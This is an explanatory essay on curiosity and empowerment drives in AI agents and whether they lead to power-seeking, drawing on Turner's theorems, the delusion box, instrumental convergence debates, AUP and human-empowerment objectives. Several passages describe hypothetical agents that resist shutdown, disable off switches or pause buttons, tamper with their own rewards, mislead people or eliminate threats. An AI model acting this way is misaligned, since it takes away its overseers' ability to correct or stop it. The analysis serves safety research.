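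*CURIO* (2026) applies a prediction-error bonus to a model that learns while it works on one open problem. When the model chooses an unlikely token, it receives a bonus that depends on how hard the resulting change in its internal state is to predict. The paper warns that a state that is hard to predict may not contain a new idea.

### Problems that the model sets itself

The bonuses above change how a model explores a problem that someone else has chosen. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, lets the model write its own problems, in the form of short computer programs:

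1. The model proposes a program and an input.
2. A computer runs the program, checks that it always gives the same output and records that output.
3. One part of the record becomes the question. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from examples.
4. The model tries to answer several times, and the computer checks each answer.
5. The same model trains on two rewards, one for solving problems and one for proposing good ones.

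If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a problem is

r_propose = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

A problem the model solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves in half of them earns 0.5. A problem it always or never solves earns nothing. ULEE chooses its goals by a similar rule.

The rule measures current difficulty, not learning progress. Suppose a program calculates a complicated checksum and prints only its last bit. The output is the same on every run, so the program passes the second step, but a model that can't do the calculation will guess correctly half the time. The model then receives a reward of 0.5 whenever it proposes this problem, even if it never gets better at solving it. A reward for measured progress would eventually fall to zero, though measuring progress would take many more attempts.

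A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 after training only on problems it had set itself. It did slightly better overall than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. This is some of the best evidence that self-chosen practice can compete with assigned practice. The mathematics results also show that the benefit extended beyond the kind of problem the model had set itself. But the model had already learned from much human code and mathematics, and its practice was possible only because a computer could check every answer.

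### A language model as judge of what is interesting

A task may be learnable but not worth learning. An agent in Crafter could practise collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and make measurable progress each time. *OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, uses learning progress to identify tasks on which the agent is improving, and a language model to filter out those that are uninteresting given what the agent can already do, such as small variations on familiar tasks. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also uses language models to write new environments as code.

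Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that the approach works in practice, but doubt that it will take agents very far. A language model trained on human text can estimate what a person would want to learn next. But a machine learns differently and already knows different things, so what teaches a person may not teach the machine. They add that current language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. It is also unclear whether a model could tell a promising direction from a dead end in fields that nobody has explored.

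Measuring learning progress partly answers the first objection, since progress depends on the agent rather than on human taste. The language model could still reject a task that people find tedious but would teach the agent a lot, such as a long series of nearly identical throws that reveals a rule of physics. The island study supports the second objection. Agent 12 judged climbing to be a dead end, although learning to jump onto platforms would have let it reach most of the places it never visited.

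### Measuring a language agent's empowerment

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* proposes an algorithm called EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment from records of an agent's interactions.

Suppose a web agent tries to open one of eight equally likely pages. If it always succeeds, the page it reaches gives 3 bits of information about its choice. This falls to 1.5 bits if it stays on the home page in half its attempts, and to zero if it ends up on the same page every time. The success rate also falls across these three cases, so the strong correlation between empowerment and task performance is unsurprising. Estimated empowerment also depended on the size of the model, the length of its memory and whether it reasoned in writing before acting.

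The two measures can still diverge. An agent that reliably opens the page after the requested one also has 3 bits of empowerment, but it fails every time. High empowerment shows that an agent's choices have distinct effects, but these may not be the effects someone asked for. The paper also finds that moments of high empowerment are often turning points in an interaction. Logging in to an account could be one, since it makes many more actions possible. Measuring empowerment could help people monitor an agent even when they don't know its goal.

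### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration more directly. It is a collection of games without instructions, so a player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best language model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

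The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes observations and actions between the game and the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its input. The model was the same in both cases, so much of the gap between the two scores came from how the harness handled past experience. On the island, too, what an agent learned from exploring depended heavily on how it kept its records.

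An agent can therefore explore an unfamiliar game very well without receiving a curiosity reward while it plays. Each game can be won, and learning how it works helps the agent win, which gives the agent another reason to explore. *Reward is Enough* similarly argues that curiosity can develop in the service of another goal.

Researchers can't tell from the scores whether explicit drives are also unnecessary in training, because OpenAI may have trained the model with an exploration bonus or on similar games. To find out, they would have to train one copy of a model with an added intrinsic reward and another without it. The closest existing comparisons are the small experiments on mathematics and information retrieval, in which a bonus sometimes raised the score by a few points and sometimes added nothing.

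## Whether these drives seek power or ever stop

The worry about curiosity and empowerment as goals is that they are both open-ended and power-seeking. A drive is open-ended if no state satisfies it, so the agent always has something to gain by changing its situation. It is power-seeking if it leads the agent to gain or keep the ability to achieve a wide range of outcomes.

Whether an agent seeks power is independent of whether it ever stops. An agent that prints the digits of π on a fixed machine never finishes, but it needs no control over anything else. An agent that has to win a single chess game is done when the game ends, but it might take over other people's computers to be more certain of winning.

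### Which drives run down

Learning progress and compression progress stop rewarding an agent for anything it has mastered, so they are open-ended only if there is always something new to learn. Prediction error can provide reward forever, but an agent may collect it from one source of noise without exploring further. Novelty bonuses shrink with every visit to a state but never quite reach zero.

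Information gain also shrinks but never reaches zero. For the coin of unknown bias, the first million flips yield about 9.4 bits, and the second million add only about half a bit. Even a tiny penalty per flip would eventually outweigh the reward.

Empowerment, by contrast, rewards the agent for its position, even if nothing changes. An agent in a fixed world therefore settles down. In Klyubin's maze, for example, an agent on the best cell has 5.52 bits of empowerment and no reason to move. But an agent that can change its world by building tools or adding sensors may never settle, because each doubling of the outcomes it can reliably choose between adds another bit, however many it already has.

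Only empowerment rewards control directly. The other drives lead to power-seeking only if control helps the agent learn or find new things.

### Two measures of power

In most discussions of AI risk, power is a means to some other goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure for this case, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

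Here R is a reward function, V_R(s) is the return from state s under the best policy for R, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. A state therefore has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

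A small example, adapted from the paper, compares POWER with empowerment. Suppose an agent is in one of three situations. In the first, it is permanently off. In the second, it is on a platform and can stay there or move onto a slope, from which it slides back after one step. In the third, it has two platforms and can stay on either. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Situation | Empowerment | POWER with γ = 0.9 |
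|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| A platform and a slope | 1 bit | 0.59 |
| Two platforms | 1 bit | 0.67 |

An agent that is off receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. With two platforms it can choose the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. The slope is worth less than a second platform because the agent can be there only every other step. Both measures rank being off last, but empowerment does not distinguish the slope from a second platform because it counts only where the agent could be at the end of its horizon.

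As an agent's options multiply, its POWER levels off while its empowerment keeps growing. If the agent can choose among N places and stay in any of them, its POWER is close to N/(N + 1) and its empowerment is log₂ N bits. Going from 1,000 places to 2,000 raises POWER from 0.9990 to 0.9995 but raises empowerment by one bit, as much as going from one place to two. In this example, an agent that values power as a means soon has nearly all it can use, while an agent rewarded for power itself gains the same amount from each doubling of places.

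Empowerment can also overstate power. The robot that could move its fingertip to 1,024 positions within a millimetre had ten times the empowerment of the one that could cross a room, but could barely affect its reward on a task. An empowerment agent seeks power as defined by its sensors and horizon, which may be much less power than people fear.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Turner and colleagues' theorems compare a reward function with versions of itself that assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can either be off or go to one of the two platforms, and its reward is 1 for being off and 0 for either platform. It will choose to be off. Moving the reward of 1 to each platform in turn gives two more reward functions, and the agent stays on under both.

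In general, if one option can lead to everything another can, apart from a relabelling of states, at least as many rearrangements of rewards among states favour the first option as the second. Turner and colleagues apply this to agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave is only one of many places where it could end up, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Their example is Pac-Man, where most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, even if they have nothing to do with the game's score.

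The theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent fully observes. Turner and colleagues say the theorems do not prove that a real superintelligent agent would seek power, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise.

Even an optimal agent does not always seek POWER. In one example, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is still best for two thirds of reward functions, because going to the state with more POWER would be a detour. An agent whose reward is power itself would choose the first action, because it has no other goal.

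Power-seeking can be instrumental or intrinsic. An agent that seeks power instrumentally, to achieve another goal, stops when it has enough or when gaining more would hinder that goal more than help it. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks power intrinsically because its designer made power the goal, so predicting this doesn't require a theorem about what most goals favour.

### Does an ideal reward-seeker maximise empowerment?

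The connection would be much stronger if the best possible reward-seeking agent also maximised empowerment, and *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that it does. The paper starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

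Their central equation has the form

variational empowerment = I − D

Here I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what follows, and D measures how far Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions are from the optimal policy. As Self-AIXI learns, D falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent ends up maximising empowerment, and that an agent can therefore seek power for its own sake as well as to gain reward.

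The equation supports only the weaker conclusion that reducing D makes the estimate of I more accurate. If I is 1 bit and D falls from 0.4 bits to zero, the left side rises from 0.6 bits to 1 bit, but I does not change. Suppose the agent's reward is highest when it is off. The optimal policy is then to shut down, and Self-AIXI can learn to predict this perfectly, so D is zero. Yet shutting down puts the agent in the state with the least empowerment.

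Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation also treats two different probabilities as the same, because it replaces the decoder used to estimate empowerment with the optimal policy. The decoder gives the probability of an action once its outcome is known, while a policy gives it beforehand. If an agent presses one of two buttons at random and each lights a different lamp, the policy gives the chosen button a probability of 1/2, but the decoder, given the lamp, gives it 1. The penalty D is also their own addition to Self-AIXI's objective. Its weight is adjustable, and setting it to zero restores the original objective.

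The link between universal AI and empowerment is therefore an interpretation, not a proof. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as "primarily conceptual". But their distinction between the two kinds of power-seeking does not depend on the equation. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few, where both give the same short-term reward. An agent that cares only about that reward could choose either, while an empowerment agent prefers the region with more actions.

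### Agents that want only to know

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an ideal curious agent, whose only goal is to explore its whole world as well as possible, with no teacher to supply rewards. Like AIXI, the agent considers every program that could be producing its observations. It seeks observations that would rule out as many of these programs as possible, giving more weight to programs it considers more probable.

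Suppose eight programs are equally likely. One experiment would rule out four of them, whatever its result, while another would give a different result under each program and so leave only one. The agent chooses the second, which yields 3 bits of information instead of 1. Afterwards it has nothing left to learn and no reason to prefer one action over another. If the agent considers every computable world, it isn't guaranteed to reach that point, because some program always matches everything seen so far but makes different predictions about what comes next.

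*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it finds improbable, so noise distracts it. An information-seeking agent avoids this problem by maximising expected information gain. Both eventually explore optimally in any computable world without randomness.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploring against collecting reward. That makes them better explorers, but it also removes a restraint. Because they value only knowledge, they won't skip an experiment just because it would lose more reward than its result is worth, as a reward-seeking agent would.

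### The delusion box

An agent might be able to satisfy its drive by tampering with its own senses, which would make power over the outside world less useful to it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this possibility by comparing four ideal agents that can use an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent writes, so the agent can replace its real observations with false ones.

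| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Feeds itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out possible worlds | Does not use it consistently |

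The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a probability of 2/3 is enough. It can falsify the reward and leave its other observations intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves to the real world, because their success depends on the observations.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using the box, because it can't learn much about the outside world from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows which world it is in, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They present their results as arguments, not rigorous theorems.

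Agents with practical curiosity rewards may lack this resistance. An agent with a prediction-error bonus could create its own noisy television by programming the box to produce complicated static that its world model can't learn. Empowerment would make the box even more attractive. If the agent can put any picture on a black-and-white screen of 64 by 64 pixels, it has 4,096 bits of control over its next observation, far more than it is likely to have in the real world.

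*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining an agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Observations that falsely show a finished task would then not count as success. This depends on the model being accurate, and the paper's example of an inaccurate model is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

An agent with a delusion box could still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can change the agent's own code. Once the reward-seeking agent has set its reward to the maximum, the only thing it can lose is the code that keeps the reward there. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, or make one safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeking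 agent keeps exploring but becomes more cautious.

### What an agent needs in order to learn

A curious agent learns nothing while it is switched off. If it expects to learn 2 bits an hour for the next thousand hours, it would lose 2,000 bits by shutting down, and it would accept any smaller loss of information to stay on. It may also need resources, such as a larger telescope or more computing time, and access to places that people have closed, such as a locked laboratory. On a small scale, Csaky's robot would make the same calculation and buy a sharper camera if it planned far enough ahead.

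Learning also makes an agent more powerful, whether or not it wants power. Turner and colleagues describe a world with five final destinations, where the agent is very unlikely to discover by chance how to reach two of them. If the destinations' rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about the world can expect a reward of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three destinations, it can expect 3/4, and with all five it can expect 5/6.

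In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats both survival and information as forms of power. He measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. Free information never makes this set smaller, because the agent can ignore it. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually obtain by doing nothing.

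These arguments show that an incentive exists, but not how strong it is. An agent with a library of unread books may learn more by reading them than by breaking into a laboratory. The incentive to take risks for knowledge grows when easily accessible sources run out, or when people would forbid the most informative experiments.

### Would a curious machine spare humanity?

Elon Musk argued the opposite when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. He said a maximally curious AI trying to understand the universe would be the safest kind, because it would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without it.

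The argument has some support in the theory. People keep producing new books, tools and arguments, so a learner can get much more from them than from a rock. Destroying people would also be irreversible. Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it fewer options. A patient curious agent would have a similar reason not to destroy something it might want to study later.

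But the agent may not be interested in the same things as Musk. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get more reward from static than from a conversation, and one rewarded for learning progress stops getting reward from whatever it has understood or can't understand. Humanity would also have to compete with other uses of the same land, energy and matter. An agent driven only by curiosity would favour a particle accelerator the size of a country over the people living there if it expected more information from the accelerator.

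An agent can also preserve people without treating them well. Biologists keep fruit flies alive to learn from them, and they control what the flies eat and when they breed. A knowledge-seeking agent might keep a small population of people and run experiments they would never agree to, since an unpleasant experiment can be as informative as a pleasant one. Musk's argument gives a curious agent a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep most people alive or to protect anyone's freedom or welfare.

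### Is power a goal for most agents?

The case that curious agents seek power draws on instrumental convergence, the broader argument that agents with very different goals will want the same means, including power. Tarsney finds some truth in this argument for agents whose goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one choice gives such an agent every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely than not to pick the larger set, and will almost certainly pick it if it extends the smaller one in every direction.

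Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that, for these choices, no ranking by power can predict what every such population of agents will prefer. His proof uses two options, shown here with three outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The table gives each option's expected value when a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0.

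| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Finds two of the three outcomes good | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Finds only one outcome good | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, while one that is hard to please prefers the second. An empowerment agent takes the first however easy it is to please, because that option gives it 0.58 bits of control over the outcome and the second gives only 0.21. Its choices are therefore more predictable than those of an agent with an unknown goal, and they will sometimes differ from those of agents that want power as a means to something else.

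Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would be useful for almost any goal. He thinks it predicts less when many agents compete, because seeking power is then risky. He also points out that one agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. If four friends ordering a pizza would each accept whatever the others suggest, each has complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, gaining power usually means taking it from someone else.

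Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power is useful to most agents, they may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To disempower humanity, an AI would have to want power much more than it cared about the harm.

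Thorstad also objects to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. He argues that the theorems mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which is different from wanting to control people. He also argues that counting rearranged reward functions is weak evidence about an agent whose goals come from training, because training does not assign rewards to outcomes at random. Similarly, a kind person is not likely to become cruel just because most rearrangements of their values would be.

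His third objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as different ways of counting sheep. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. Either the problem has an easy solution, or a sensible agent would treat all these states as roughly equivalent to being off. In the second case, the number of states was never good evidence about shutdown.

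These objections have less force against an agent trained purely on empowerment. It has no concern for other people to weigh against power, and nobody has to guess its goal from a random distribution. Dreamland might still attract it. If its sensors could tell 1,024 of Dreamland's states apart and it could choose freely among them, entering would give it 10 bits of empowerment. Thorstad's objections apply in full to curious agents, because the case against curiosity still depends on showing that knowledge requires dangerous amounts of power.

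### Reasons to expect less

Curiosity may run out. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's analysis, each additional bit of stagnation halves the chance of another discovery, so an agent has less and less reason to keep studying. The curious Mario agent that got stuck at a difficult point lost its skills instead of looking for a more powerful way through. A more capable agent would get stuck less often, so this argument applies better to present systems than to all possible ones.

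A short horizon also limits how much control is worth having. With five possible moves, a five-step horizon allows at most 11.6 bits of empowerment, and a factory that takes a year to build adds nothing. Discounting has a similar effect, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 as much as an immediate one. Short-sighted agents can still accumulate power gradually if each small step increases their options, but they won't make large sacrifices for benefits that come only much later.

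The agent may also find an easier source of reward than gaining influence over the world, which is slow and uncertain. It could watch static, wiggle its fingers or enter a delusion box. Ring and Orseau's survival argument makes this less reassuring, but it assumes an agent clever enough to anticipate threats to its source of reward. Many agents could get stuck on such a reward long before they could defend it.

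Rewarding curiosity during training does not necessarily produce an agent that has curiosity as a goal. Training changes a network's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely, and the finished agent may never compute the curiosity bonus again. Dai and colleagues' mathematics models did best when the bonus faded before training ended. Such a small, temporary bonus probably makes a model more likely to try unusual approaches without giving it a lasting goal of seeking surprise.

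Training can turn a means into something like a goal, though. Thorstad describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such examples involve very simple systems, and that a language model could easily explain the mistake. A model that can explain a mistake may still make it, but this example doesn't show that a capable model would turn a small curiosity bonus into its main goal.

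### In simulations and beyond them

Empowerment agents have gathered materials and protected themselves in Crafter, and in a grid world one fetched a key because it let the agent reach more places. Curious agents avoided death in Atari games, which Turner and colleagues cite as a case of survival serving curiosity. This behaviour depended on the games sending a dead agent back to a familiar start. If each death had led to a new level, the same reward would have favoured dying. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents sought out danger.

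These results show that the drives can lead agents to survive and gather resources without a task reward. They do not show agents resisting people, because Crafter and the video games contained nobody with the authority to switch the agent off. The agents also could not buy computing power or extend their own bodies, so the experiments cannot show whether an empowerment agent would keep expanding once it had the means.

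Researchers could test this more directly by putting an off switch in a simulated world and letting a second agent, standing in for a person, decide when to use it. They could then measure how much reward an agent gives up to keep the switch out of reach, and compare agents trained on empowerment, information gain and an ordinary task. Varying the horizon and which variables count as control would show whether any resistance comes from the drive itself or from how it was set up.

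## Limiting the drives or aiming them at human power

Researchers who want these drives without the power-seeking have proposed limiting the drives or rewarding the agent for increasing people's control instead of its own. Every limit reduces capability to some extent, because it removes time, places or changes the agent could have learned from.

### Limits on time, place and scope

The simplest limit is to use the drive only in training, as in reward-free pre-training or with Dai and colleagues' fading bonus. The agent then gets no reward for exploring after training, so it may adapt poorly when its surroundings change. These experiments measured performance on later tasks and did not test whether an agent keeps seeking control after the reward ends.

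Designers can also confine the agent to a simulated world. Cloos and colleagues cut their island agents off from the Internet, from each other and from the simulator's source code. An agent can experiment freely in such a place, but what it learns may be false elsewhere. On the island, for example, throwing a rock hard creates cubes. The study did not test whether the barrier would hold against an agent that tried to get out. More generally, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended search is useful because it produces things its designers did not foresee, and that this also makes it hard to control.

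A shorter horizon removes the incentive to seek distant power, but also the incentive to do slow, useful work, such as gathering wood for a tool that takes fifty steps to make. Small changes in the horizon can also have large effects. Suppose a lift six steps away can take the agent to any of 1,000 floors in one more step. The lift adds nothing to the agent's empowerment at a horizon of six steps, but at seven it makes a thousand new outcomes reachable. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes this objection to penalising empowerment to prevent side effects, an idea Amodei and colleagues had considered earlier.

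Rewarding an agent only for control over chosen variables removes its incentive to practise anything else. Ji and colleagues' ant, for example, learned to kick a ball only because its reward depended on the ball. But this doesn't restrict how the agent gains control. A robot rewarded only for control over a door might still lock out the person who keeps closing it.

Finally, a designer could cap the reward so that the drive can be satisfied. If an empowerment reward stopped rising at 5 bits, the agent would gain nothing from being able to choose among more than 32 outcomes, and it would stop developing there. It would still have a reason to protect the options it had. If there were a 1% chance that someone would switch it off and reduce its reward to zero, its expected reward would be 4.95 bits, and it could recover the missing 0.05 by hiding the switch. Treating an expected reward of 4.9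 bits as enough would remove that incentive, but only for risks of up to 2%. None of the empowerment agents in the earlier experiments had a capped reward.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's own method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Q_i(s,a), the return it could get from that reward if it started with action a in state s. It then compares the action with doing nothing, written ∅:

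Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ·Penalty(s,a)/Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the sum of the returns Q_i(s,∅), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and an agent that waits could get returns of 6 and 4 from them. If pushing a crate changes these returns to 3 and 5, the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.67 × 4/10, or about 0.27.

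Turner hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many random goals will also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escapes shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

He tested AUP in five small grid worlds, normally with 30 random auxiliary rewards, though he reports that five were enough.

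| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP, looking one step ahead | AUP, looking nine steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

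The off switch shows why looking ahead matters. The agent has two steps in which to disable it before shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a return of 250 and waiting one step first gives 249, so the penalty is only 1. The agent that looks nine steps ahead compares being on with being off, so its penalty is about 250.

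This agent accepted shutdown and therefore never reached its goal, which was the best available result in that test. Too strong a penalty also stops useful work. With λ above 1, agents never finished a task if finishing it ended the episode, because ending the episode reduced every auxiliary return to zero.

The agents that looked nine steps ahead had perfect models of tiny worlds. Turner also applied AUP to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by fixed rules, and reports that it avoided side effects without hurting task performance. But he does not claim to have a method that reliably prevents power-seeking, and his agents pursued tasks rather than empowerment. An empowerment reward would conflict with AUP. Making a pickaxe, for example, raises the returns available from many auxiliary rewards, so AUP would penalise the change that empowerment rewards.

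### Rewarding a person's control

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. A robot that protects someone's empowerment tries to keep that person alive and able to act, and doesn't need to know what the person wants.

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), by Yuqing Du and colleagues, made this a practical objective for an assistant. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain that AvE replaces empowerment, which is hard to compute, with the variance of the states a person would reach by acting at random. If a closed door confines someone to three equally likely cells of a corridor, the variance of their position is about 0.67. If opening the door gives them nine equally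 likely cells, the variance rises to about 6.67. An assistant that maximizes this variance would therefore open the door without asking where the person was going. However, a wind that blew people about would also raise the variance, even though it would reduce their control.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) note that AvE and a later method that learns effective empowerment mostly used simple environments resembling grid worlds or video games. The paper applies empowerment to assistants that suggest code. These assistants often propose a long block of code that the programmer accepts and then has to repair because one assumption in it was wrong.

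Their method, Empower, trains the assistant on existing programs, without any ratings from people:

1. It cuts a program at a random point.
2. A language model estimates the probability of each possible length of the text that follows.
3. Empower keeps the longest piece whose probability stays above a threshold, 2^(−η).
4. The assistant trains to suggest that piece and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. The first three together have a probability of 0.85, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.34. The assistant learns to stop after three and leave the fourth, which may be a real decision, to the programmer.

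A person's next token cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy, so typing predictable text is not empowering. Unpredictable text is not necessarily empowering either, since a variable's name can be hard to guess yet make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues trained assistant models on Gemma-3-27B's solutions to 4,138 competition problems. The same language model then simulated the programmer on 554 other problems. For one small assistant model, training with Empower more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative.

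They also ran a study with 18 people, who did not know which assistant they were using. The comparison assistant was an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens at a time.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

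Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use Empower. They accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the rival assistant, so its advantage probably lay in fewer interruptions and repairs. This is fair evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them. It doesn't show that empowerment is the best way to train one, because the rival had no training in when to stop. The right threshold is also unsettled, since the simulations used 0.80 while people in a pilot study tended to prefer about 0.06.

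Ellis and colleagues warn that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment instead, which would create a general power-seeking agent.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Channel capacity describes what a person could control with perfect knowledge and judgement. Heitzig and Potham ask how likely a fallible person would be to reach each of many possible goals. Their measure of person h's power in state s is

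W_h(s) = log₂ Σ V_h(s,g)^ζ

V_h(s,g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g when they want it, and the sum covers all goals. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliable control. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has log₂(4·0.25) = 0 bits, although the channel capacity is still 1 bit.

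The probabilities allow for mistakes, habits and social norms. They also rest on the assumption that people expect the worst of any action the robot hasn't ruled out. A row of unlabelled buttons is then useless to people, so the robot has an incentive to label the buttons and commit to doing what the labels say.

To combine many people's power, the robot uses

U(s) = −[Σ 2^(−W_h(s))]^η

An η slightly above 1 discourages the robot from giving people much less power at one time in exchange for more at another. The sum inside the brackets protects those with little power. Reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 adds 0.5 to the sum, while raising one other person's from 1 bit to any higher amount subtracts less than 0.5. The robot therefore has no incentive to remove someone's last choice between two options to benefit one other person. But this protection fails when enough others benefit,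 since raising three people from 1 bit to 2 subtracts 0.75, more than the 0.5 added by the one person's loss.

The robot also maximises only softly, meaning it usually picks the better action but sometimes picks another. Heitzig and Potham hope this will prevent flaws in the measure from causing extreme behaviour.

They worked out on paper what such a robot would do in several simple situations. For example, it would limit the length of menus. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. With ζ = 2, a menu of 19 options gives them about 2.4 bits of power, while a menu of 100 gives only 1.5 because they choose wrongly so often. Before obeying an order from a patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, the robot would ask them to confirm it twice. It would also usually divide resources equally between two people.

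Other results are less reassuring. The robot would generally keep its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it estimated that it greatly increased people's power, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about how others will behave if that made them cooperate better. An agent can therefore resist shutdown to preserve people's power as well as its own, depending on how useful it thinks it is.

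Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a grid world where a locked door separated one person from their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, so it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test shows that a robot can find a helpful plan of several steps without guessing what someone wants. The test did not include any buttons, deception or second person. Heitzig and Potham call for independent experts to look for ways the approach could fail.

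### Options that people do not want

People sometimes want fewer options. Someone giving up smoking may ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. Heitzig and Potham's robot might hide them too, but only if it predicted that smoking would later reduce the person's power enough. It is designed to form no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so it would not treat the request as evidence of what the person wants.

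Like empowerment, the formula can also overvalue trivial control. It weights all goals equally, so being able to reliably set a lamp to any of 1,024 colours counts as 10 bits of power, while being able to choose between living at home and living in a hospital counts as 1 bit. A designer could leave lamp colours off the list of goals, but would then be deciding for other people which of their choices matter.

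### Helping one person at another's expense

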